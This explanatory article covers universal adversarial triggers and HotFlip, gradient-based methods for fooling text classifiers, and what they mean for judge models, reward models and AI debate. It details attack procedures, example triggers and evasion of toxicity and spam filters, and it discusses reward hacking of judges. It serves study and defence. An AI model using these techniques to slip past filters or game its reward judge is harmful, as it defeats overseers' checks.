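# Universal adversarial triggers and nonsense inputs that fool text classifiers

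## Text classifiers, adversarial inputs and the question about judges

A universal adversarial trigger is a short sequence of words or characters that pushes a text classifier towards one chosen output, whatever text it accompanies. Triggers often mean nothing to a reader. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) named them in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (NLP is natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language). One of the triggers they found, "zoning tapping fiennes", makes a sentiment classifier label many favourable film reviews as unfavourable when it is placed in front of them.

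Triggers are a security problem because a spammer could use one to get past a filter. They also matter because developers use text classifiers to grade what other AI models write, and train those models to earn high grades. If three stray words can change a classifier's grade, it is unreliable on text containing those words. It is harder to tell whether it is also unreliable on an essay, a proof or a debate speech, and this matters to anyone who trains a model against it.

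### How a classifier turns text into a label

A text classifier assigns a text one label from a fixed list, such as positive or negative for a review. It first splits the text into tokens, which can be characters, whole words or pieces of words, and looks up an embedding for each one. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred long. Training adjusts these numbers so that tokens with similar uses tend to have similar embeddings. The layers of a neural network then combine the embeddings into a single list that represents the whole text. In BERT, a widely used model of this kind, that list belongs to an extra token at the front of every input, as the textbook chapter *Masked Language Models* explains. A last layer multiplies this list by a table of weights to get one score for each label.

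A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If $z_i$ is the score of label $i$, then

$$P(\text{label } i) = \frac{\exp(z_i)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}$$

Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, give an example with six labels, whose scores are 0.6, 1.1, −1.5, 1.2, 3.2 and −1.1. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities, giving 0.74 to the label with a score of 3.2 and 0.10 to the runner-up. The probabilities always add up to one, so a classifier that can only choose between "positive" and "negative" will assign one of them even to a string of random characters, and it can do so with 99% confidence.

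Training a classifier requires a measure of its error, called the loss. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a classifier gives a review a 70% probability of being positive. The loss is 0.36 if the review is positive and 1.2 if it is negative. A classifier contains many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and the gradient lists how fast the loss would rise with a small increase in each one. Training changes each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this with more examples.

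An attacker can use the same calculation to fool the classifier, by keeping the parameters fixed and measuring how the loss responds to small changes in the input. For a photograph, this gradient is most of what an attacker needs, because a pixel can get slightly brighter or darker. Text can't be changed so gradually. The embedding of "good" is one point in a space of several hundred dimensions, and a small move along the gradient leads to a point that belongs to no token. The attacker has to jump to the embedding of another token, and the gradient at "good" is only a rough guide to the loss that far away. Trying every combination is also impractical, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 125 trillion sequences of three. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) uses one gradient to estimate the effect of every possible swap.

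### Adversarial examples, universal attacks and transfer

An adversarial example is an input built to make a model err, such as a spam message with one letter altered so that the filter lets it through. Each message usually needs its own alteration, but a universal attack works across many inputs, as when the same phrase at the top of every message gets most of them through. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and gradients, for instance because the filter is free to download. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the filter's outputs. An attack transfers if it also works on a model other than the one it was developed on, as when a spammer finds a phrase by testing it on a home-made filter and then gets it past a commercial one. Wallace and colleagues point out that universality and transfer together make attacks much easier, since one person can do the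 search and anyone can paste in the result.

Universal attacks on text grew out of research on images. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a universal perturbation, a single faint pattern of pixel changes that would alter a classifier's label for most photographs. They changed no pixel value by more than 10, whereas the brightest pixel in an average photograph has a value of about 250. Their patterns changed the labels of 78% to 94% of 50,000 test photographs, depending on the network. The pattern computed for one network, VGG-19, also changed more than half the labels on each of five others. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack*, describe how the idea was extended to audio, video and text.

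A universal perturbation to an image is nearly invisible, so a person still sees the same dog or bus, and the mistake is clearly the classifier's. A trigger in text is visible and might change what the text means. Ebrahimi and colleagues give the example of a review that calls a film good, where replacing "good" with "bad" should change the label. An added phrase exposes an error only if the right answer is the same with and without it.

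### Judge models, reward models and debate

A judge model is a model whose verdict on a text is used as an evaluation or a training reward. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critical study of language models as judges, describes the usual setup, in which the judge receives one or more texts, a criterion such as accuracy or style, and sometimes a reference answer. It returns a score, a ranking or a label, perhaps with an explanation. Many judges are now general-purpose language models with grading instructions, but they still have much in common with sentiment classifiers. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, and Jurafsky and Martin observe that this is itself classification, with each word as a class. A language model instructed to print "A" for a correct answer is therefore a text classifier with letters as labels.

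*Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a judge's verdict as a training reward. During training on factual questions, the judge (OpenAI's GPT-4o) received the question, the right answer and the trained model's answer. The model received a reward of 1 if the judge printed "A" and 0 otherwise. The paper warns that a less capable judge may pass answers that are wrong but very long, and that the model will then learn from the judge's error. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score rises without an improvement in quality.

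A reward model is a judge model that returns a single number. It learns from preferences, typically pairs of answers with the better one marked, and training raises the preferred answer's score relative to the other's. It otherwise works like a classifier, turning tokens into embeddings and embeddings into a score.

Debate is a proposal for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) suggested a zero-sum game in which two models answer a question and then take turns making short statements, after which a human judge picks the one that gave the most true and useful information. If lying is harder than refuting a lie, as they claim, training the models to win should also train them to tell the truth.

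But human judges are slow and expensive, so Irving and colleagues expected a model trained to predict the human verdict to decide most debates, with people checking how closely it agrees with them. In that version the judge is a reward model, so any weakness of reward models is also a weakness of debate.

### Fluent text, coherent text and perplexity

Much of what follows depends on keeping apart four kinds of text that a judge might receive. All the examples here are invented.

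| Kind of text | Example | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsense | bridge of of lantern ] ninth thereupon mauve | Nothing |
| Fluent but incoherent | The bridge is an important part of the city, and it is important to note that the bridge is one of the most important parts of the bridge. | Read it without stumbling, and find no claim that holds together |
| Coherent | The bridge opened in 1931. It has two lanes each way, and about 9,000 cars cross it on a weekday. | Understand it and check it |
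| Argument | The city should close the bridge this winter. Inspectors found cracks in two cables in May, and by September the cracks had grown. | Check the facts, and ask whether they support the conclusion |

Text is fluent if a language model assigns it high probability, whether or not it makes sense. Text is coherent if its parts fit together into something a reader can understand and assess. An argument, good or bad, is coherent text that gives reasons for a conclusion.

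Fluency has a standard measure. A language model can give a probability to a whole sentence, and Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, illustrate this with "all of a sudden I notice three guys standing on the sidewalk", which is far more probable than the same words shuffled. Longer texts always have lower probabilities, so researchers correct for length. The result is the perplexity of a text of $N$ tokens:

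$$\text{perplexity} = P(w_1 w_2 \ldots w_N)^{-1/N}$$

Perplexity is roughly the number of options a language model chooses between at each step. In a toy language with only the words red, blue and green, every text has a perplexity of 3 if the model gives each word the same probability. If it gives red a probability of 80% and the other two 10% each, "red red red red blue" has a perplexity of only 1.89. Low perplexity indicates fluent text, and a row of unrelated tokens usually scores very high.

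One limit of perplexity as a test is that its value depends on the language model used, and comparisons between models with different vocabularies mean little. A more serious limit is that it measures how predictable a text is, so a perplexity filter can reject nonsense and still accept fluent but empty text. The sentence about the important bridge would probably score well because it repeats stock phrases, while a precise argument full of names and figures might score worse. Coherence has no comparably simple formula. *Masked Language Models* lists one part of it, how well a sentence follows from the one before, as a task for a classifier, but a coherence classifier would also make mistakes that an attacker could look for.

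### The two claims

People who cite triggers as a warning about judges may be making either of two claims. The exploitability claim is that a judge has exploitable regions, which are sets of inputs on which it errs in a way that a search can find and use. The reachability claim is that a writer or debater producing coherent text would end up in those regions through the training or search that developers actually apply to it.

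Exploitability does not imply reachability, as a rough count illustrates. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ sequences of ten tokens. Suppose that ordinary prose has a perplexity of 20 under some language model, which means roughly 20 plausible continuations at each step. Then about $10^{13}$ ten-token sequences are fluent, or one in $10^{34}$ of the total. A judge could therefore be wrong about almost every possible sequence and still be right about everything that anyone would write. Finding a meaningless trigger does not establish whether the judge is also wrong about a good deal of ordinary prose.

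An attacker with gradients picks each token for its effect on the loss, so the result may not resemble English unless someone adds a constraint. A model in training usually has no access to the judge's gradients. It writes something, receives a score, and becomes more likely to write whatever scored well. It can't be rewarded for a trigger it never writes. But a small lapse from good prose that scores slightly higher can lead to a larger one, and a long training run allows many such steps.

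A debate also has an opponent, and a small experiment by Irving and colleagues on images of handwritten digits shows how much this can matter. The judge was a fixed classifier that saw only six pixels of each image, and when those pixels were chosen at random it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. Two players, one honest and one lying, took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, each using a search with full access to the judge. Although the judge had many errors to exploit, the honest player won 88.9% of the games in which the liar had to commit to one false digit at the start. The lies that succeeded clustered in particular weak spots, such as passing off a 5 as an 8. But the players could only reveal true pixels, whereas a debater who writes text can write anything.

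It is also not obvious that an opponent helps against a trigger. Irving and colleagues argue that if one debater tries to manipulate a human judge, the other can win by pointing this out. But a universal trigger, by definition, works on most texts it accompanies, and in a debate that text includes the opponent's complaint. Irving and colleagues also state that debate is not meant to solve robustness problems. Formal work such as *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) analyses the game as superintelligent debaters would play it, whereas reachability concerns the debaters that training produces.

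The two claims need different evidence. One working trigger, even a gibberish one, is enough to show that the judge in question is exploitable. Evidence for reachability has to come from misleading texts that a reader can follow, or from training runs in which a writer or debater finds a judge's weak spots without being steered toward them. The type of mistake the judge makes also matters. A careful person might also be fooled by an obfuscated argument, which contains a false step that neither its author nor its opponent can locate, but would not be fooled by three stray words in front of a film review.

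## HotFlip: choosing a character change from the gradient

HotFlip finds small edits that make a text classifier choose the wrong label. Ebrahimi and colleagues posted it in 2017 and presented it at the 2018 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. In one of their examples, a news item says that the South African township of Soweto is marking its 100th birthday "in a mood of optimism". Their classifier correctly labelled the item world news, with 57% confidence. After HotFlip changed the last letter of "mood" to a capital P, the classifier labelled the item science and technology news, with 95% confidence.

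HotFlip chose this edit by ranking every possible single-character change with one gradient, without running the classifier on each.

### The flip estimate

The classifier in this example takes in text one character at a time, so each character is a token. A one-hot vector represents a character as a list with one entry for every character in the alphabet, where the character's own entry is 1 and the rest are 0. If the alphabet is a, b, c and d, the letter b is (0, 1, 0, 0) and the letter d is (0, 0, 0, 1). To change b to d, one adds (0, −1, 0, 1) to the vector for b. This change is a direction in the space of inputs, just as "two steps east and one north" is a direction on a map.

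Let $J(x)$ be the classifier's loss on a text $x$. The gradient of $J$ has one partial derivative for every entry of every one-hot vector, and each gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that entry alone grew slightly. Now take a swap from character $a$ to character $b$ at position $i$, and call its direction $v$. If the loss kept changing at its starting rate all the way along $v$, the total change would be the gradient multiplied by $v$, entry by entry, and added up. Every entry of $v$ is zero except a −1 for $a$ and a 1 for $b$, so only two terms survive:

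$$J(x+v) - J(x) \;\approx\; \nabla_x J(x)^\top v \;=\; \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(a)}}$$

The estimated effect of swapping one character for another, which Ebrahimi and colleagues call a flip, is therefore one partial derivative minus another. HotFlip picks the position and new character that make this difference largest.

HotFlip is fast because a neural network computes all its partial derivatives together. A forward pass runs the text through the network to get the loss, and a backward pass works back through the layers to produce the derivatives. With an alphabet of 70, a news item of 200 characters has 69 possible replacements at each position, or 13,800 flips in all. Measuring each flip directly would take 13,800 forward passes, whereas HotFlip needs one forward pass, one backward pass and 13,800 subtractions.

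### A worked example, and where the estimate fails

Suppose a classifier with four labels gives the headline "Late goal wins cup" an 80% probability of being sports news, which is a loss of 0.22. An attacker considers replacing the "l" in "goal" with k, q or z. The partial derivative for "l" at that position is −0.4, and the table gives the others. The figures are invented.

| New character | Partial derivative | Estimated rise in loss | Estimated loss | True loss | True probability of "sports" |
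|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 52% |
| q | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.52 | 0.45 | 64% |
| z | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.22 | 1.50 | 22% |

The estimate for k is close. But q has the highest estimate, and the classifier still gives the right answer a fairly high probability after that change. The attacker should have chosen z, which cuts the probability of "sports" to 22%. The other three labels then share 78%, so at least one of them must be more probable than "sports".

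The estimate for q fails because a flip is a full step from one character to another, and the loss can rise steeply at the start of that step and then fall before the end.

How often this happens depends on the model and the tokens. Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019), in *White-to-Black*, attacked a character-level classifier that detects rude or disrespectful comments. Changing its classification took an average of 56 random flips, or 4.5 flips chosen by a HotFlip search. They then used the gradient only to shortlist flips and ran the classifier on each one, which reduced the average to 3.2. The gradient estimate is evidently good for characters, though some of its first choices are wrong.

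The gradient estimate is much less exact for whole tokens, probably in part because there are tens of thousands of them to rank. *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (Su, Nakov and Cardie, 2024) compared estimated and true rankings for a document retrieval model. The gradient identified the best swap 9% of the time and placed it in the top ten 58% of the time. *How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested replacing up to 30% of the tokens in passages given to the language model GPT-2, whose average loss on the clean text was 3.92. Taking the swap with the highest estimate at each position raised the loss to 8.91, while testing the top 100 swaps and keeping the best raised it to 11.65. Random swaps reached 8.52 in a separate comparison, so the top estimate alone did little better than random swaps. The two runs may have changed different numbers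 of tokens, however, because the search discards any swap that fails to raise the loss. Later attacks therefore tend to use the gradient to make a shortlist and forward passes to choose from it.

### Insertions, deletions and longer edits

HotFlip can also insert and delete characters by treating each operation as a series of flips. Inserting "h" into "cat" to make "chat" changes the second character from a to h, the third from t to a, and the fourth from a blank to t. HotFlip estimates the effect of the insertion by adding the estimates for the three flips. A deletion works the same way, except that the later characters move left.

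This sum would favor longer shifts because they change more positions. HotFlip corrects for this by dividing the sum by the length of the direction vector. A change made of $N$ flips has $N$ entries of −1 and $N$ entries of 1, so its vector has length $\sqrt{2N}$, which is 1.41 for a single flip and 2.45 for the insertion in "cat".

One edit is often too few to change the label, so HotFlip uses a beam search to combine several. At each step, the search extends the partly edited texts it has kept and keeps the highest-scoring results (10 in the main experiment). The score of a sequence of edits is the sum of their estimates, each computed on the text as it stood after the previous edit. A greedy search would be simpler, making the best single edit, computing a new gradient and repeating, but it could miss the best pair of edits, which may not include the best single one.

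For a beam of width $b$ and a budget of $r$ edits, this takes on the order of $br$ forward passes and as many backward passes. A search that measured every candidate would need about $brL|V|$ forward passes, where $L$ is the length of the text and $|V|$ is the size of the alphabet. With a beam of 10, a budget of 20 edits and the earlier 200-character item, the gradient method needs about 200 forward and 200 backward passes, while measuring every candidate would need about 2.8 million forward passes.

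### The news experiment

The main test used AG's News, a dataset of short news items in four equal classes: world, sports, business, and science and technology. It has 120,000 training items and 7,600 test items. The classifier was a CharCNN-LSTM, a network that builds a representation of each word from its characters and then processes the words in order. Ebrahimi and colleagues let the attack change up to 10% of the characters in an item. They also required every altered word to be absent from the vocabulary, because swapping one real word for another might change the meaning. For example, "goal" could become "goaz" but not "goat".

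On a tenth of the test set, the attack changed an average of 4.18% of the characters to get a wrong label with at least 50% confidence. It still succeeded on more than 90% of the items when the threshold was raised to 90% confidence. About 80% of the edits were flips, and deletions outnumbered insertions by two to one. An attack that tried random character changes, without gradients, did much worse.

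The classifier's representations of altered words suggest why such small edits work. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that the words represented most similarly to "pas!t" were "pasturing", "pasture" and "pastor", while those nearest to "loral" included "moral" and "coral". A classifier that looks up whole words would treat "loral" as unknown and might still classify the sentence correctly from the other words. The character-level network computes a representation for every string, and a misspelling's representation is often close to that of the wrong word.

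They then tried adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data. A full beam search for every training text would have been too slow, so they computed one gradient per text and made the highest-ranked flips all at once, changing up to 20% of its characters. They measured the results on the whole test set, using an attack that could only flip characters and had no minimum confidence requirement.

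| Training data | Errors on unaltered news | Success rate of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary news items | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| Plus examples from random character changes | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| Plus noise added to the embeddings | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| Plus HotFlip examples | 7.65% | 69.32% |

Training on random changes barely helped, which suggests that random typing errors seldom hit the weak spots HotFlip finds. Training on HotFlip's examples helped far more and made the classifier slightly better on ordinary news, but the attack still worked about seven times in ten. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute this mainly to the beam search used at test time, which is a stronger attack than the quick one used in training. Researchers have since built stronger defences on the same idea. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) uses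 HotFlip swaps both to attack reward models and to train them.

### What readers made of the altered news

The classifier's mistakes matter more if people can still read the altered news items, so Ebrahimi and colleagues asked crowd workers to label 600 items that the classifier had labelled correctly in their original form. They had altered 300 of the items, and the classifier mislabelled all 300. The workers' median accuracy was 87.49% on the clean items and 85.71% on the altered ones.

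Gil and colleagues found similar results with rude comments edited by a second neural network, which was trained to imitate HotFlip. Annotators called 89.8% of the original comments toxic and 87.6% of the edited ones.

These exploits are much closer to normal text than a string of unrelated words would be. The altered article is still coherent, and if the original was an argument, the altered version is too. But the misspelling gives no reason for the label; the classifier has only misread a word. A human writer would type "oBposition", another of HotFlip's edits, only by accident or to fool a classifier.

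Character-level classifiers are now uncommon, and HotFlip's character gradients do not apply to models that split text into words and pieces of words. These models are still vulnerable to misspellings, however. In *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024) searched for effective character edits by running the classifier on each candidate edit. On AG's News, they fooled a BERT classifier 98.51% of the time, with an average of 3.68 character edits. On three other datasets, their attack fooled Llama 2-Chat 7B, a general-purpose language model from 2023, between 93% and 97% of the time.

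### Replacing whole words

Ebrahimi and colleagues also applied the flip estimate to whole words. The calculation is the same, except that the one-hot vector has an entry for each word in the vocabulary. But meaning is harder to preserve, because changing a single word can reverse it.

The HotFlip paper tested word swaps on a sentiment classifier, using sentences from film reviews. The two words in a swap had to be the same part of speech, and their embeddings had to have a cosine similarity above 0.8, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. The attack could not replace very common words such as "the", or change a word into another form of itself, such as a plural. Under these conditions, one or two swaps fooled the classifier on only 41 sentences, or 2% of the test sentences that it had labelled correctly.

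In one of the 41 examples, a reviewer had written that "'enigma' is a good name for a movie this deliberately obtuse and unapproachable", and changing "good" to "terrific" changed the label. The sentence is still plainly hostile, and if anything more sarcastic, but the classifier seems to have given too much weight to one strongly positive word. Unlike a misspelling, the new wording is ordinary English that a reviewer might well have written without trying to fool a classifier. Ebrahimi and colleagues called such examples interesting but too rare to be much of a threat to word-level models.

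The 2% is early evidence that exploits become scarce close to normal text, but it comes from one small classifier and depends heavily on the conditions. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) showed how much the conditions matter for TextFooler, a later attack that swaps words for synonyms. The attack fooled BERT classifiers on 85% to 95% of the texts in five datasets, but human judges were on average unsure whether its edits preserved meaning. Morris and colleagues raised the similarity thresholds until judges generally agreed that the edits preserved meaning, and added a grammar checker. The success rate fell to between 5% and 15%. When they removed the word similarity threshold but kept the other conditions, it rose to between 53% and 87%.

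Researchers disagree about how many of the looser edits should count. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) used human ratings and a probability analysis to conclude that 96% to 99% of the edits from four word-swapping attacks fail to preserve meaning. A more recent attack did little better. In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025), human evaluators found that 7% of the altered texts kept their meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. Nearly all of these texts targeted a classifier that was already adversarially trained, which may have forced the attack to make cruder edits.

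By contrast, *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), which introduced TextFooler, reports that people gave the original and altered text the same label 92% of the time for film reviews and 85% of the time for a task about whether one sentence follows from another. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Hauser and colleagues' test is stricter than necessary for showing that a classifier errs. Changing "dull" to "slow" alters what a review says but leaves it unfavourable, so a classifier that switches to "positive" has still made a mistake. Grammar also matters when judging whether a writer would ever produce the text, and Morris and colleagues' checker found that half of TextFooler's edits added grammatical errors.

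Even the strictest of these experiments tests only sentences close to the original. Suppose the rules allow HotFlip to change six words in a review sentence, with three permitted replacements for each. That makes 18 versions with one swap and 135 with two. A writer starting from scratch can choose from billions of sensible sentences that vary in order, length, tone and content. A low success rate among 153 near-copies is therefore weak evidence of how a judge would treat the rest.

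HotFlip's edits are also specific to one text. Swapping "good" for "terrific" worked in the review of *Enigma* because of the words around it, and would do nothing for most other reviews. This makes the edits harder to reuse, but a network can learn to choose them. Gil and colleagues trained one to imitate HotFlip, and it could choose flips for comments it had never seen, without access to the target's gradients. They used it to edit 136 toxic comments, and Perspective, Google's toxicity detector, no longer labelled 42% of them toxic. However, the network had learned from thousands of worked examples of a white-box attack, which a writer rewarded only for a judge's score would not have. In 2019, Wallace and colleagues searched for a reusable exploit more directly, by applying the flip estimate to a whole batch of texts at once.

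## Three nonsense words that reverse a sentiment classifier

Wallace and colleagues wanted a string that would work in front of any review, so their search changes only the added words.

### What the search minimises

The attacker first picks the label to cause, for instance "negative", and collects reviews that are really positive. Write $x_1, \ldots, x_N$ for the reviews and $s$ for the trigger, and let $J_y(s, x_n)$ be the classifier's loss on the trigger followed by review $n$, with the target label $y$ treated as if it were correct. Wallace and colleagues look for the trigger with the lowest average loss:

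$$\min_{s}\; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} J_y(s, x_n)$$

This loss is low when the classifier gives "negative" a high probability. HotFlip instead raises the loss on the true label. The two aims are equivalent when there are only two labels, but with three or more, setting a target label lets the attacker choose which wrong label the classifier predicts.

The search minimizes average loss, so the trigger it returns may not be the one that changes the most labels. Raising the probability of "negative" from 1% to 10% lowers the loss on a review by 2.3, but the classifier still calls the review positive. Raising it from 45% to 55% lowers the loss by only 0.2 but changes the label. The search can therefore favor triggers that reduce the loss on reviews whose labels never change.

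### How the search picks its words

The search starts by putting "the the the" in front of every review in a batch. A forward and a backward pass give the gradient of the loss at each of the three added words, and the search averages these gradients over the batch. For the word at position $i$, it then looks for the replacement

$$w^* = \arg\min_{w}\; g_i^\top (e_w - e_i)$$

Here $g_i$ is the averaged gradient, $e_i$ is the embedding of the current word, and $e_w$ is the embedding of any vocabulary word $w$ that might replace it. The formula is HotFlip's flip estimate with embeddings in place of one-hot vectors and an averaged gradient in place of a single one. For every model that Wallace and colleagues attacked, ranking the entire vocabulary this way took less computation than one forward pass.

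An invented example shows what the averaging does. Suppose embeddings have two dimensions, "harbour" is one unit from "the" along the first, and "violin" is one unit from "the" along the second. The batch has four favourable reviews, and the classifier gives each a 30% probability of being negative, so the loss for the target label is 1.2.

| Review | Gradient at "the" | Estimated change in loss from "harbour" | Estimated change in loss from "violin" |
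|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−1.1, −0.6) | −1.1 | −0.6 |
| 2 | (0.3, −0.7) | +0.3 | −0.7 |
| 3 | (0.2, −0.6) | +0.2 | −0.6 |
| 4 | (0.2, −0.9) | +0.2 | −0.9 |
| Average | (−0.1, −0.7) | −0.1 | −0.7 |

An attack on the first review alone would choose "harbour". If the estimate is right, that word cuts the loss to 0.1 and raises the probability of "negative" to 90%. On the other three reviews, it makes "negative" less likely than before. An attack using the averaged gradient would choose "violin", which is weaker on the first review but brings the probability of "negative" to between 55% and 74% on all four. The search doesn't need to calculate each row separately, because a single calculation with the averaged gradient gives the same result as averaging the four estimates.

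Since the estimate is rough for whole words, the search uses it only to draw up a shortlist. For sentiment, Wallace and colleagues took the 20 best candidates at each position, tried each one in the trigger with a forward pass over the batch, and kept the word with the lowest loss. The search works from left to right and tests 60 candidates per round for a three-word trigger. Lengthening the shortlist improved the results greatly. Beam search helped little or not at all on classifiers, but much more on reading comprehension. For word-level sentiment, the beam had a width of one.

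The search then computes new gradients and goes through the positions again until the trigger stops changing. It may not find the best trigger, because a different set of three words might do better even when no single swap helps. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) reran the method as a baseline for their own attack. The five-word trigger it found reduced the classifier's accuracy on favourable reviews to 10.7%, but the eight-word trigger reduced it only to 15.5%, although the extra words gave the search more combinations to try.

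### The results on film reviews

The reviews came from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which contains single sentences from film reviews, rated for sentiment by crowd workers. According to Song and colleagues, the two-label version has 6,920 sentences for training, 872 for development and 1,821 for testing. Wallace and colleagues searched for triggers on the development sentences and measured their effect on the test sentences, which played no part in the search.

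The main classifier was a bidirectional LSTM, a network that processes a sentence word by word in both directions. It used word2vec embeddings trained on a large body of other text. It classified 86.4% of the test sentences correctly. The second classifier used ELMo, a network that computes a word's representation from its characters and the words around it.

| Classifier | Attack | Trigger | Accuracy without trigger | Accuracy with trigger |
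|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | Positive to negative | zoning tapping fiennes | 86.2% | 29.1% |
| word2vec | Negative to positive | comedy comedy blutarsky | 86.6% | 23.6% |
| ELMo | Positive to negative | `u^{b` | 89.1% | 51.5% |
| ELMo | Negative to positive | `m&s~` | 90.1% | 52.2% |

Each accuracy is measured only on the reviews that the attack tried to flip. Guessing at random between two labels would give 50%, so an accuracy of 29.1% means that the trigger pushed the classifier towards the wrong label. The classifier called 71% of favourable reviews unfavourable, including sentences full of praise. When Wallace and colleagues varied the length of the trigger, a single irrelevant word reduced accuracy on favourable reviews to 46%, and ten words reduced it to 13%.

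The ELMo classifier needed a different search because ELMo gives a word a new embedding in each context, which leaves no fixed list of word embeddings to rank. Wallace and colleagues instead searched over characters, starting from "aaaa" and building one invented word from a set of 94 ordinary keyboard characters. The results look even less like language than "zoning tapping fiennes". They probably work for much the same reason as HotFlip's misspellings, since ELMo also builds words out of characters.

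These percentages are historical because they come from small models built before 2020. The LSTM that Song and colleagues attacked had 8.7 million parameters. Wallace and colleagues also applied the method to the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model released in 2019, and found a six-token trigger that made it generate racist text.

### Why the search could not use sentiment words

Wallace and colleagues banned sentiment words from the triggers. Without a ban, the obvious way to make a bad review look good is to put "amazing" in front of it, and a classifier that then labels it positive has not clearly made a mistake. A person might read "Amazing amazing amazing. The plot makes no sense" as sarcasm or a mixed review. When Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026) allowed such words in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, their search returned "sucks lifeless lifeless".

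The banned words came from a list that Minqing Hu and Bing Liu published in 2004 with a study of customer reviews. According to the documentation page *Sentiment lexicon from Bing Liu and collaborators*, the version in tidytext, a software package for text analysis, has 6,786 entries, each marked positive or negative. Banning these words makes the classifier's errors much easier to interpret. "Zoning tapping fiennes" contains no opinion about a film, so a favourable review with those words in front is still favourable.

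Because the ban removes openly positive and negative words, the search has to use words associated with one sentiment for less obvious reasons. "Comedy" expresses no opinion, but Arockiaraj and colleagues found that it was among the three most frequent words in the favourable training sentences, after excluding words such as "movie" and "film". "Blutarsky" is a character in the 1978 comedy *Animal House*, and "Fiennes" is the surname of a well-known actor.

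The rarity of the trigger words probably matters too. Song and colleagues found that the words in "zoning tapping fiennes" appear 14 times on average in the dataset, compared with 6,700 for the words in ordinary reviews. Very common words such as "the" inflate the second figure, but the trigger words are still unusual. A classifier has little chance to learn that a word is irrelevant if the word appears only a few times in training.

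The trigger looks strange partly because of the experiment's design. The search did not favor grammatical or meaningful text, and the experiment banned the words people would use to praise or attack a film. The trigger's oddness therefore doesn't show that the classifier fails only on odd text.

The ban on sentiment words was also incomplete in some later work. Song and colleagues excluded a list of such words, yet their baseline search returned "vividly riveting soar", which most readers would take as praise. This trigger cut accuracy on unfavourable reviews from 82.6% to 9.1%. In *MINIMAL*, Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021) report removing words from the same list that Wallace and colleagues used, but one of their triggers is "worthless endurance useless", which cut accuracy on favourable reviews from 93.6% to 9.6%. Both attacks look stronger than the original, but some of the extra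 strength may come from words that express an opinion.

### A parallel attack on news classifiers

Behjati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues developed another universal attack on text at the same time, described in *Universal Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*. They adapted the idea from images, where Moosavi-Dezfooli had helped to introduce it. Wallace and colleagues credit this as parallel work and describe their own search as stronger.

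Behjati and colleagues use projected gradient search, which starts with random words and goes through the texts one at a time. For each text, it computes the gradient of the loss at the embedding of every added word and takes a step in the direction that raises the loss. The step rarely ends exactly on a word, so the search picks the vocabulary word whose embedding has the most similar direction. This basic version does not average across texts. The trigger becomes universal because the search updates it on a long series of texts.

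The step size is hard to choose. If the step is short, the nearest word may be the one the search started from, so nothing changes. A long step relies on the gradient far from where it was measured, and the nearest word may lie well off the intended line. Wallace and colleagues' rule avoids rounding to the nearest word by scoring every real word directly, however far away it is. They also tried a projected version, which converged more slowly.

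Behjati and colleagues tested their attack on AG's News, the dataset used in the HotFlip experiments. Adding the word "abandonware" to the front of every item cut an LSTM's accuracy from 93.4% to 49.7%, and adding three words cut it to 25.4%. The three-word attack pushed almost every item into the science and technology class. A quarter of the items belong in that class, so 25.4% is about as low as this attack could push accuracy.

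The one-word result with "abandonware" depended heavily on the setup. Against a bidirectional LSTM, the best single word the search found lowered accuracy only from 93.2% to 89.1%. Against the original LSTM, placing a single word at the end of the input instead of the beginning left accuracy at 88.7%. The three-word attack was more robust and lowered the bidirectional network's accuracy to 28.5%.

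Behjati and colleagues had no equivalent of the banned list, so their search returned words such as "abandonware", "stellarators", "non-OS", "supercookies" and "astrobiology", which are evidence of science and technology news just as "amazing" is evidence of positive sentiment. They suggest that the science and technology class is the easiest to push items into because its technical words seldom appear in other news. A football report that opens with "abandonware" is still about football, so the label is wrong. But the classifier has given too much weight to a word that is usually good evidence, which is a more ordinary mistake than responding to "zoning".

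### How many triggers there are

Wallace and colleagues started the search from several random strings and found that every run ended with a similar loss. They take this as evidence that "zoning tapping fiennes" is one of many effective triggers. The later reruns support this. Song and colleagues' search returned "drown soggy timeout", which cut accuracy on favourable reviews from 89.0% to 18.9%, and Singla and colleagues' search returned still other strings.

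However, the triggers share some words. Song and colleagues' baseline search produced triggers of three, five and eight words against favourable reviews, and all three contain "soggy" and "timeout". Some of the variety may therefore come from different arrangements of a fairly small set of powerful words.

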